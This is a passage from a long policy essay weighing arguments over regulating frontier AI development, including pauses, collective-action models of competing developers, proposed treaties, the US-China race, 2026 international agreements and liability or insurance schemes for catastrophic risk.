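Ngo's doubt about governments' skill is plausible because so much recent progress came from companies. But it matters mainly if a government takes over building AI or dictates how companies build it.

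Wei Dai, another commenter, who has arguably lived under a totalitarian government and whose parents certainly did, responded differently to the fear of totalitarianism. Dai thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself raises the risk of totalitarianism, and supports a pause partly to give more time to work out how to avoid it. Kokotajlo agreed. In the same discussion, RussellThor described a belief that existing technology leads towards totalitarianism. On this view, computers let a state watch its people more closely than Stalin could, and language models on everyone's phone could make organised protest impossible.

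Rudi C, whom Dai was answering, expected regulation to have the opposite effect. Rudi C thought the politically likely rules would stop some AI research but let centralised powers continue in secret, which would almost surely end in dictatorship. Which of them is right depends on the rule. Requiring companies to disclose what their most capable internal systems can do would make it harder for a company or an official to gain power in secret. A ban that exempts the armed forces would give the most capable systems to the people best placed to misuse them against citizens.

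### Control on a world scale

Thierer argues against a global AI regulator, and especially the kind of worldwide surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in 2019 as a way to stop the most destructive technologies. He doubts that states would comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. South Africa and Iraq also ignored it. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Britain had just announced £900 million for AI computing, including a supercomputer able to run such models.

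Checking compliance would also be difficult. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are hard to obtain and have few uses, but data and computing power have countless harmless uses. Thierer thinks a global authority would have to watch scientists everywhere in real time. He argues that this would discourage useful research and, quoting an earlier essay by Tabarrok, warns that it could itself become a tyranny. *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a similar argument about enforcing a pause and places the burden of proof on those who want one. Thierer prefers professional norms and constant dialogue among states and developers, although he accepts that treaties can limit some malicious uses and that autonomous weapons may need stricter rules.

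Surveillance on that scale may not be necessary. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. Governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons, and this has not led to a world dictatorship. But controlling the supply chain may not work for long. Landau-Taylor notes that as algorithms improve, smaller computers become dangerous, so a long ban would have to reach further and further into private life.

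Carlsmith also questions the assumption that states would never hold back. In one of his examples, a country faces a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, and 60 percent if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. A country whose rival is rushing therefore has good reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and a better position if humanity survives may not be worth that added risk. Each side can then want to go slowly as long as the other does, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other does.

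Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. A government that doesn't will rush ahead anyway, and the Soviet example suggests how hard it can be to know whether the other side is holding back. Carlsmith supports serious efforts at restraint and is more hopeful about national rules than international ones. He concedes that international restraint could do more harm than good if it concentrates power or unwisely gives up ground to authoritarian states.

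### When advocacy is worth the risk

Suppose a campaign for some government measure has a chance p of helping, and that if it helps, it removes a percentage points of catastrophe risk. It also has a chance q of backfiring, in which case it adds b points. The campaign lowers the expected risk if

p·a > q·b

The numbers below are purely illustrative. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

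| | p | a | q | b | Expected reduction (p·a) | Expected increase (q·b) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire less likely | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.2 points | 1.0 points | Risk falls by 0.2 points |
| Backfire more likely | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points | Risk rises by 0.3 points |

With the other numbers fixed, the campaign does harm once the chance of backfire passes 24 percent. Reasonable people could easily disagree about that chance by more than the gap between 20 and 30 percent, so an argument that regulation sometimes backfires does little to show whether the campaign would do harm. Tabarrok gives reasons to think q is high, and Ngo gives reasons to think b could be large. Kokotajlo's claim that unregulated worlds are even more dangerous is a reason to think a could be large too.

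The level of risk without the campaign limits both how much risk the campaign could remove and how much it could add. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent would expect the campaign to remove at most 10 percentage points, but it could add as many as 90. Someone who puts it at 80 percent would think it could remove up to 80 points and add at most 20. These two people could agree about how often regulation goes wrong and still disagree about whether to try it. Ngo made a related point when he doubted that people with such different estimates were still natural allies.

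The numbers also depend on the policy, since a world monopoly on AI research could raise or lower the risk much more than a duty to report accidents could. Tabarrok's warning about fear applies even to mild policies, because a campaign for a modest bill may strengthen support for a bad one. Some of that harm should be counted in q·b, as should the risk of a lasting dictatorship, for anyone who considers that a catastrophe.

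### What a year of delay costs

The condition above covers only catastrophe risk, but advanced AI might also save lives. Matthew Barnett argued in the discussion under Tabarrok's essay that if AI could cure most diseases and slow ageing, a long delay would let many people die who might have lived, including, as he put it, our family and friends.

Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would accept a one-year pause. Barnett replied that it depended on the benefits, and proposed a minimum benefit. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 percent of people died each year, so in a group of 1,000, a year's delay would mean that about seven people died before the cures arrived. To make up for this, the pause would have to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by at least about 0.7 percentage points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because AI might have killed those seven people anyway. If the risk were 10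 percent, the minimum would be about 0.63 points.

Kokotajlo agreed that a pause would need to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points, but only for people who mostly want to help humans alive today and who set aside some exotic considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. People who care as much about future generations should accept a pause for a much smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would also prevent every later life. The threshold is also lower for people who expect less from AI. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a pause would need to reduce the risk by about 0.35 points.

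The two also disagreed about what a pause would achieve. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 percent, so he could hardly expect any measure to reduce it by ten points. He found it plausible that a pause could clear the bar, but was sceptical of the reasons people had given for thinking it would make AI safer.

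Bostrom (2026) has since worked out the trade-off in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Like Barnett, he considers only people alive now. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

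When waiting is possible, the best delay in years is

t = (1/s) × ln[R(m + s) / (m − n)]

Here R is the risk of launching today, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m (1/40) and n (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model's optimal delay is zero. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105. The optimal delay is then zero for an initial risk of 10 percent, about eight months for 20 percent, and about nine years for 50 percent.

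The model exaggerates the harm of a short wait, however. Its death rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, more than three times Barnett's figure of 0.7 percent. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, and with the same progress in safety, the best wait under the formula is nearly five years even if the initial risk is only 10 percent. That is probably too long, because the death rate will rise as the people now alive grow older. For a pause of a year or so, Barnett's figure is the better guide.

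Bostrom's later models allow for people who value the near future more or who dislike gambling with their lives, and these changes generally lengthen the wait. He suggests moving quickly to AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. Kokotajlo prefers similar timing. *AI pause the case for ASAP* questions the usual reasons for delaying a pause, including the idea that pausing now would leave less willingness to pause later. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

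Landau-Taylor doubts a delay would help. He thinks American institutions are in decline, so if superintelligence came later, a less competent government might have to handle it. Readers on LessWrong replied that most people who want more time want it for technical research, which can accumulate even while institutions get worse. This is a good answer if the research is making progress, but one reader was pessimistic about solving the open problems even in a hundred years.

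All these estimates assume that a pause begins and ends at the right times. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead once it ends. A short moratorium could also become permanent. Barnett had argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that this was plausible and would probably be harmful, though he noted that some moratoriums had ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974.

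Bostrom sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer slows down by itself and uses its lead to work on safety. Nobody has to enforce such a pause, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months at most. A government could hold back all the companies in its country for longer, but with a greater risk that the pause would outlast its usefulness.

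## The case for regulating frontier developers by law

The main argument for law is that a developer that slows down alone barely reduces the risk and may ruin itself. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each has a reason to carry on. Fishing crews on a shared lake, for example, would all catch more in the long run if they all fished less now, but a crew that holds back alone mostly leaves more fish for the others.

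### Five developers

Suppose five developers are training increasingly capable models, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, independently of the others. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.98^5, or about 90.4 percent, so the annual risk is about 9.6 percent. Over ten years, the risk is about 64 percent.

If one of the five companies stops, the yearly risk falls from 9.6 percent to 7.8 percent, so the company has given up its business for a reduction of less than two percentage points. Even that reduction disappears if a new rival hires its researchers, buys the chips it would have used and takes the same risks. If the new rival is more careless and adds 3 percent a year, the total rises to 10.5 percent.

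Smaller sacrifices follow the same pattern. A company that spends heavily on safety and halves its own risk lowers the total only to 8.7 percent. If all five did so, the total would fall to 4.9 percent.

A company might keep racing even if its owners fear a catastrophe. Suppose five companies are racing and each is worth $100 billion. A company that stops alone loses customers and is worth $60 billion. If all five stop, each keeps its customers and is worth $95 billion. A company that continues after the other four stop takes some of their business and is worth $120 billion. A catastrophe would make all of them worthless, so each figure has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding one.

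| Expected value of one company | The other four stop | The other four continue |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | $95 billion | $55.3 billion |
| It continues | $117.6 billion | $90.4 billion |

The company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way and continue, each ends up worth $90.4 billion, although each would have been worth $95 billion if all had stopped. Each company's owners are therefore $4.6 billion worse off, not counting the harm to the rest of the world.

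If a government requires all five companies by law to stop and reliably catches any that don't, a penalty of more than $22.6 billion makes it unprofitable to continue alone. The law also covers the newcomer that would otherwise replace a company that stopped. Without a law, the five could promise one another to stop, but each would gain by breaking the promise. A contract would bind them only if a court enforced it, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law.

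The figures are invented, and under other assumptions the law would need to do something different. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, each side prefers to go slowly once it trusts the other to do the same. If developers are in that position, they need reassurance more than punishment, and a modest penalty with good inspections might be enough. The risks may also not be independent, because developers use similar methods. If all five models shared a single flaw that would cause a disaster in all of them or none, the total risk would be 2 percent, and one company's withdrawal would not change it.

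Leaders of two frontier developers have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his company could not simply slow down, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between themselves.

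Such remarks are easy to make, and a company can use them as an excuse for carrying on. Anthropic has also dropped its earlier promise to pause alone. But if Hassabis and Amodei mean what they said, a rule that bound their competitors would let them do what they already want to do.

### Yudkowsky's argument for a worldwide ban

In the five-developer example, removing a fifth of the developers removes roughly a fifth of the yearly risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thinks superintelligence would be different. His April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, contrasts AI with coal, where blocking one power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air, whatever happens elsewhere. With AI, Yudkowsky expects everyone to die once research reaches a certain point, because nobody knows how to control something far smarter than humanity and there may be no second attempt. He thinks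 shutting down 5 percent of research would only postpone this, and would add less than 5 percent to the time left, because the pace of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it.

He doubts that stopping any single person or company would change much. If Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. Chips are the scarce resource, and Nvidia, the main supplier, can sell every one it makes, so another company would buy any chips that one gave up.

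Yudkowsky comes from a libertarian tradition, and his default is to leave people alone. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it can harm bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, he would let cities and countries try different laws. If it could kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks it calls for a treaty. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. The supporters later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

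He wants a law that would forbid any further increase in AI's general capabilities. Under a draft treaty from his organisation, governments would gather the specialised chips that train and run large models into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

Yudkowsky accepts that this requires force, and much of the essay is about what kind. Taxes also rest on force, but people know the rules and can avoid trouble by paying. In a well-run state, force comes from a few sources whose rules anyone can learn. Somebody had recently thrown a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and people have no rule they can follow to stay safe from attacks like that. Yudkowsky also argues that such attacks could not work, because AI development would continue without Altman. He thinks they damage the cause too, since peaceful movements succeed more often.

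One reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence but denied that states always punish predictably. The reader cited the English Parliament, which fought Charles I in the name of norms that the king was breaking. This is a fair objection to trusting whichever government holds power, but it doesn't provide a practical way to stop AI without a government.

A treaty also needs enforcement. If North Korea stole chips and built a data centre that nobody could monitor, Yudkowsky would have the treaty powers warn it and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the building with conventional weapons, even though North Korea is thought to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He wants the threat stated plainly beforehand, and cites one view that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because he misunderstood how other countries would respond.

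Few people will accept this part of the proposal unless they share Yudkowsky's near-certainty about the outcome. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent has to weigh it against the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war. His claim that partial restraint is useless also assumes that nobody uses the extra time well. If safety researchers make progress during a delay, even a rule that only slows AI development lowers the risk, as it does in Bostrom's model.

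Yudkowsky has a better answer to Thierer and others, who fear that a ban would require a world tyranny. For decades, an international regime greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought necessary to keep every country from building them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of this regime despite their hostility. Yudkowsky adds that, for most people, a ban on spending billions of dollars to build a superintelligence would add very little to the list of things they must not do.

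### Reporting, or a single world project

Supporters of regulation disagree widely about how much law they want. Kokotajlo's minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, but it would not stop anyone from building anything. In the five-developer example, the risk would stay at 9.6 percent a year until someone acted on what the companies revealed.

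Requiring developers to report dangerous abilities would solve one collective-action problem. A company that reveals an alarming ability on its own may frighten investors, draw scrutiny from officials and show its rivals what is possible, while competitors with the same ability keep quiet. If all of them have to report, none is put at a disadvantage for being candid. The reports would also help people decide whether stronger measures are justified, which nobody can judge well while the most capable systems are secret. But the reports would be only as good as the tests behind them, and a developer that doesn't want to find a dangerous ability can test for it badly.

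Kokotajlo's most sweeping proposal, a single United Nations project for all research on human-level AI, would end the race because only one developer would remain. If the project were as careful as one of the five companies, the yearly risk would fall from 9.6 to 2 percent. The project would have to be nearly five times as dangerous as a single company to match the risk from all five.

That calculation leaves out Richard Ngo's concern about what a monopoly might do with its power. It also assumes that no country runs a secret programme alongside the official one. Yudkowsky's treaty would be vulnerable to the same kind of cheating. He wants to prevent superintelligence for the foreseeable future, whereas Kokotajlo's project could keep moving towards human-level AI whenever enough members voted for it.

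### Would national rules hand the lead to careless rivals?

Until governments reach an international agreement, any law will bind only some of the world's developers. Critics of American regulation worry that developers in other countries would take the lead and care less about safety.

The economist Tyler Cowen made one version of this argument in a March 2026 column for The Free Press, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*. Its subtitle said that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI, however tempting it is for the government to do so. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on AI data centres, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted that AI companies would in effect become part of a national security project. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the column, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen thinks the United States would lose its lead if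 it slowed or nationalised AI.

Cowen points out that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and government attempts to build advanced software on a large scale have usually failed. He also thinks competition over military technology is a lasting feature of modern history. Without AI, countries would be competing over hypersonic missiles, lasers and weapons in space.

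Cowen does not fully trust the winner either. In the closing lines, which he quotes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he cites the Vietnam War as a reason to think the United States could. His case against nationalisation also applies to Kokotajlo's UN project, which would have to recruit the same researchers and manage the same kind of software. It is a weak argument against a duty to report, because that leaves the companies in private hands.

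Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, makes a more detailed case in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution. He accepts laws on how people use AI but doubts that any government can limit the development of more capable models worldwide, mainly because compliance would be hard to verify. Like Thierer, he points out that nuclear inspectors have physical things to look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, although companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to monitor, because a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

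Koonin adds that states tend to abandon agreements when compliance becomes burdensome, and that few would give up the military advantages AI offers. Outsiders could verify compliance in an open society but not in an authoritarian one, so a treaty might restrain only the more trustworthy side. He also expects oncologists, farmers and teachers to oppose any lasting limit because AI helps them too, a kind of opposition that limits on nuclear weapons never faced.

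Koonin's argument about verification is weaker at the frontier than he suggests. He writes that a determined actor needs only a credit card and an account with a cloud provider. That may be enough for a modest model, but the largest training runs cost billions of dollars and need huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, which is why Carlsmith and Yudkowsky think governments could control them. Koonin's argument becomes stronger if smaller computers become dangerous, as Landau-Taylor expects. It also becomes stronger if someone steals or publishes a dangerous model, because inspectors cannot recall every copy.

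Koonin recommends a law requiring frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body see them in confidence. This resembles Kokotajlo's minimal proposal, except that officials rather than the public would see the records. Koonin would also seek narrow treaties on threats such as AI-designed biological weapons and AI attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

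His colleague Niall Ferguson, a historian, has similar fears but proposes a bolder response. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. According to Koonin, Ferguson wants the US and China to move rapidly to a détente built on AI arms control.

### What safety rules would cost in the race

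Other writers accept that it matters which country leads in AI but deny that safety rules would change which one does. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

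Abiri rejects all three. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by abandoning safeguards may disappear before it becomes useful. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. A country that races carelessly may also develop abilities that soon spread to its adversaries and terrorists.

The second claim is the least secure. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a carmaker that has to reduce emissions is in a different position from a developer that has to delay a model. The argument about spreading abilities is more persuasive. If rivals can quickly copy whatever the leader builds, they will soon have its dangerous discoveries too. Kenneth Rogoff, in an article on interest.co.nz, argues that a permanent race is likely to end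 in disaster if China can eventually imitate or steal every American breakthrough. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), goes further and argues that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. He then asks how much laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act would shorten that lead.

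He estimates that METR spends perhaps $5 million a year and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, perhaps $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company doing similar work. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for rules that safety advocates may seek next, such as outside audits and devices that let governments locate chips. If training costs 2 percent more, the tenfold advantage shrinks to about 9.8 times.

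Alexander's figures can also be converted into time lost, assuming that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years and that computing power grows at a steady rate. The second and third cases below allow for the possibility that his estimate is far too low.

| Change | American advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2 percent to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
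| Rules add 10 percent | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Rules double the cost | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| The United States sells China advanced chips | About 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which suggest that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling chips directly to China would cut the advantage to about two times. Alexander finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules for fear of China also support selling it chips, and he names David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as one of them.

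He also thinks China expects to stay a year or two behind on models but hopes to win by putting them to work faster in factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, the American laws to worry about are those that burden ordinary users, such as Colorado's 2024 act, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination. Laws on catastrophic risk fall mostly on a few very large companies. Some could even help the United States keep its lead, because securing a model against escape also protects it from spies, and tracking chips makes them harder to smuggle.

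The cost estimate drew several objections. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argued that safety work cannot be separated from the rest of a company, and that the need to coordinate slows every round of development. Alexander replied that his 1 percent already included this friction, which answers the objection in principle, but the figure is still an informal guess by people in the industry. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought that location checks alone would cost much more than 1 percent, because they would require redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Another pointed out that some safety advocates want to cap the computing power used in training, and that a cap becomes more costly as companies acquire more chips.

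Alexander's argument for disclosure and testing does not extend to a long pause by the United States alone. Disclosure and testing would delay American developers by a few days, or a few weeks if he is wrong by a factor of five. A one-year pause that China did not join would use up half or all of the American lead. Chinese developers would have time to catch up, though perhaps by less than a full year, because they would have fewer American advances to copy. Alexander notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Abiri thinks American leads are short and Alexander thinks the current one is long, but on either view the delay from a law like SB 53 is acceptable and a long pause by one country is risky. Those who want a long pause therefore need other governments to agree.

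### Where international agreement stands

The broadest agreement so far favours light regulation. On 2 September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, the G20 group of large economies adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI mainly as a source of growth. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that all members, including China and Russia, supported the American framework behind it. Members prefer to rely on existing regulators rather than create new ones for AI, but still disagree about oversight and safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Governments give up very little under the agreement, which may explain its broad support.

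The United States and China have also started to discuss the dangers directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The channel could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it does nothing to stop either country from building more capable models.

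Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. The United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations.

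Britain wants something more specific. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to use it to conclude a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

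- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second guardrail is close to Kokotajlo's minimal proposal, and the third would add outside checks. None of the guardrails limits training or penalizes violations, so the Compact as announced would not yet change the incentives of a developer tempted to continue alone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It will have trouble writing one for the first guardrail. The institute told Burnham in a letter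 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The politics may be just as difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on Politico, reported that Britain will have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight schedule. The United States had rejected centralised international control of AI before the Johannesburg summit of November 2025, where India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact of his own (Deccan Herald).

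Burnham's government also intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If negotiations drag on, London-based Google DeepMind could keep building more capable models for years without a British law written for them.

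## Proposals that combine private and public action

An international agreement may be years away, and even with one, many people who fear a catastrophe would not trust governments alone to prevent it. Some of them want the state to make developers admit inspectors or pay for the risks they create, while private bodies decide how to make AI safe. Others want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but prepare to impose them later.

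### Charging developers for the risk

Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, has asked what a strict libertarian should want done about AI. If a neighbour's factory spreads lead dust, a libertarian could call for the neighbour to pay for the damage instead of asking the state to close the factory. A large enough bill would give the neighbour a good reason to switch to another metal. Soares would treat AI developers the same way, since they risk other people's lives without paying for it.

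Limited liability weakens a company's incentive to prevent catastrophes. Its owners can lose only what they put into it, and its victims bear the rest. Soares regards this as a subsidy for risk. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but victims can't collect more than the company is worth, so its expected payout is at most $10 billion. Other people bear at least $990 billion. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $500 billion to the world but at most $5 billion to the company. If the precaution cost $6 billion, the company would save money by refusing to take it.

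Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, makes a similar point in *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He imagines a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. He concludes that a company has little incentive to prevent such an attack if prevention is expensive. This slightly overstates the problem, because the threat of losing $800 billion is still a serious incentive. But that incentive is no stronger for $5 trillion of damage than for $800 billion.

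Courts may not make developers pay even that much. According to Noema, developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victims can prove that it would have prevented the harm. There may be no established precaution against a new kind of accident. Supporters of compulsory insurance therefore tend to favour strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless.

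Ordinary insurance works well for smaller harms. In Soares's example, a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of doing ten times as much damage as they could pay for. If they pool their money, each gives up about a tenth of what they own, on average, and whoever causes the damage can pay in full. But no pool could cover $100 trillion. Trout (2025) puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and doubts that any single company can buy more than $20 billion of coverage.

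Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another option, in which rival developers would share the liability that a failed company cannot pay. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety methods. The table applies these ideas to the trillion-dollar company.

| Arrangement | Most that victims could collect | Expected payment | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays alone | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |
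| It also carries $20 billion of insurance | $1.02 trillion | $10.2 billion | 1.02% |
| Four rivals of the same size cover what it cannot pay | $5 trillion | $50 billion | 5% |
| The government charges for the full risk in advance | Not applicable | $1 trillion | 100% |

Only the advance charge makes the company face the whole cost. It would also take everything the company owns, so the company would have to close or become much safer. If the company cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, the charge would fall to $10 billion.

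### Paying a claim after extinction

Soares proposes "apocalypse insurance", in which AI developers would pay everyone whose lives they put at risk. They would pay in advance because nobody would be left to make a claim after human extinction, so an insurer could sell ordinary cover against it for almost nothing. He compares this to billing airlines for the tiny chance that a plane will crash into someone's house. Both sides can gain if the risk is small and the benefits are large, but developers who can't afford the payments would have to stop.

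One reader replied that a payment made in advance is closer to a tax than to insurance, and that its effect depends on who sets the rate. Soares mentions prediction markets, but their prices would not reflect the risk of extinction, just as share prices don't. Another reader calculated the payments from superforecasters' estimate that AI has a 0.38 percent chance of destroying humanity by 2100. If the world is worth twenty years of its economic output, AI companies would together owe about $100 billion a year until then. A 10 percent chance would raise that to about $2.6 trillion a year. The largest companies might manage $100 billion between them, but $2.6 trillion would probably end frontier development, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide whether the industry survived.

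Some libertarians would dislike giving anyone that power. One objected that the scheme punishes people for harm they are only expected to cause, and that lawmakers could use the same discretion against many other activities. Consent is also a problem, since some people would refuse any sum. If developers could pay with a share of future wealth, a company might promise humanity 91 percent of the universe instead of 90 and not change its behavior.

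Soares doubts the world is organised well enough to run such a scheme, and he wasn't proposing it as a finished policy. He supports a state-enforced shutdown because states are the means available.

Trout's version is more practical. The government would act as insurer of last resort for disasters that no private company will cover, charge developers according to their risk, and spend some of the money on safety. Officials could set the charge by surveying experts, including the developers, and rewarding honest answers. However, they could not easily check the answers' accuracy, and developers would lobby for a lower charge. Because developers would pay before any disaster, even a rough charge would give them a reason to reduce the risk of extinction. The threat of a lawsuit cannot do this, since nobody would be left to sue.

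### Insurers as inspectors

Compulsory private insurance would do little to increase what victims could collect from a large developer, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion themselves, although some startups could not. Trout expects more benefit from the insurer's self-interest. An insurer that could lose $20 billion has good reason to inspect a developer's precautions, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst ones. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. An AI insurer might also fund safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone.

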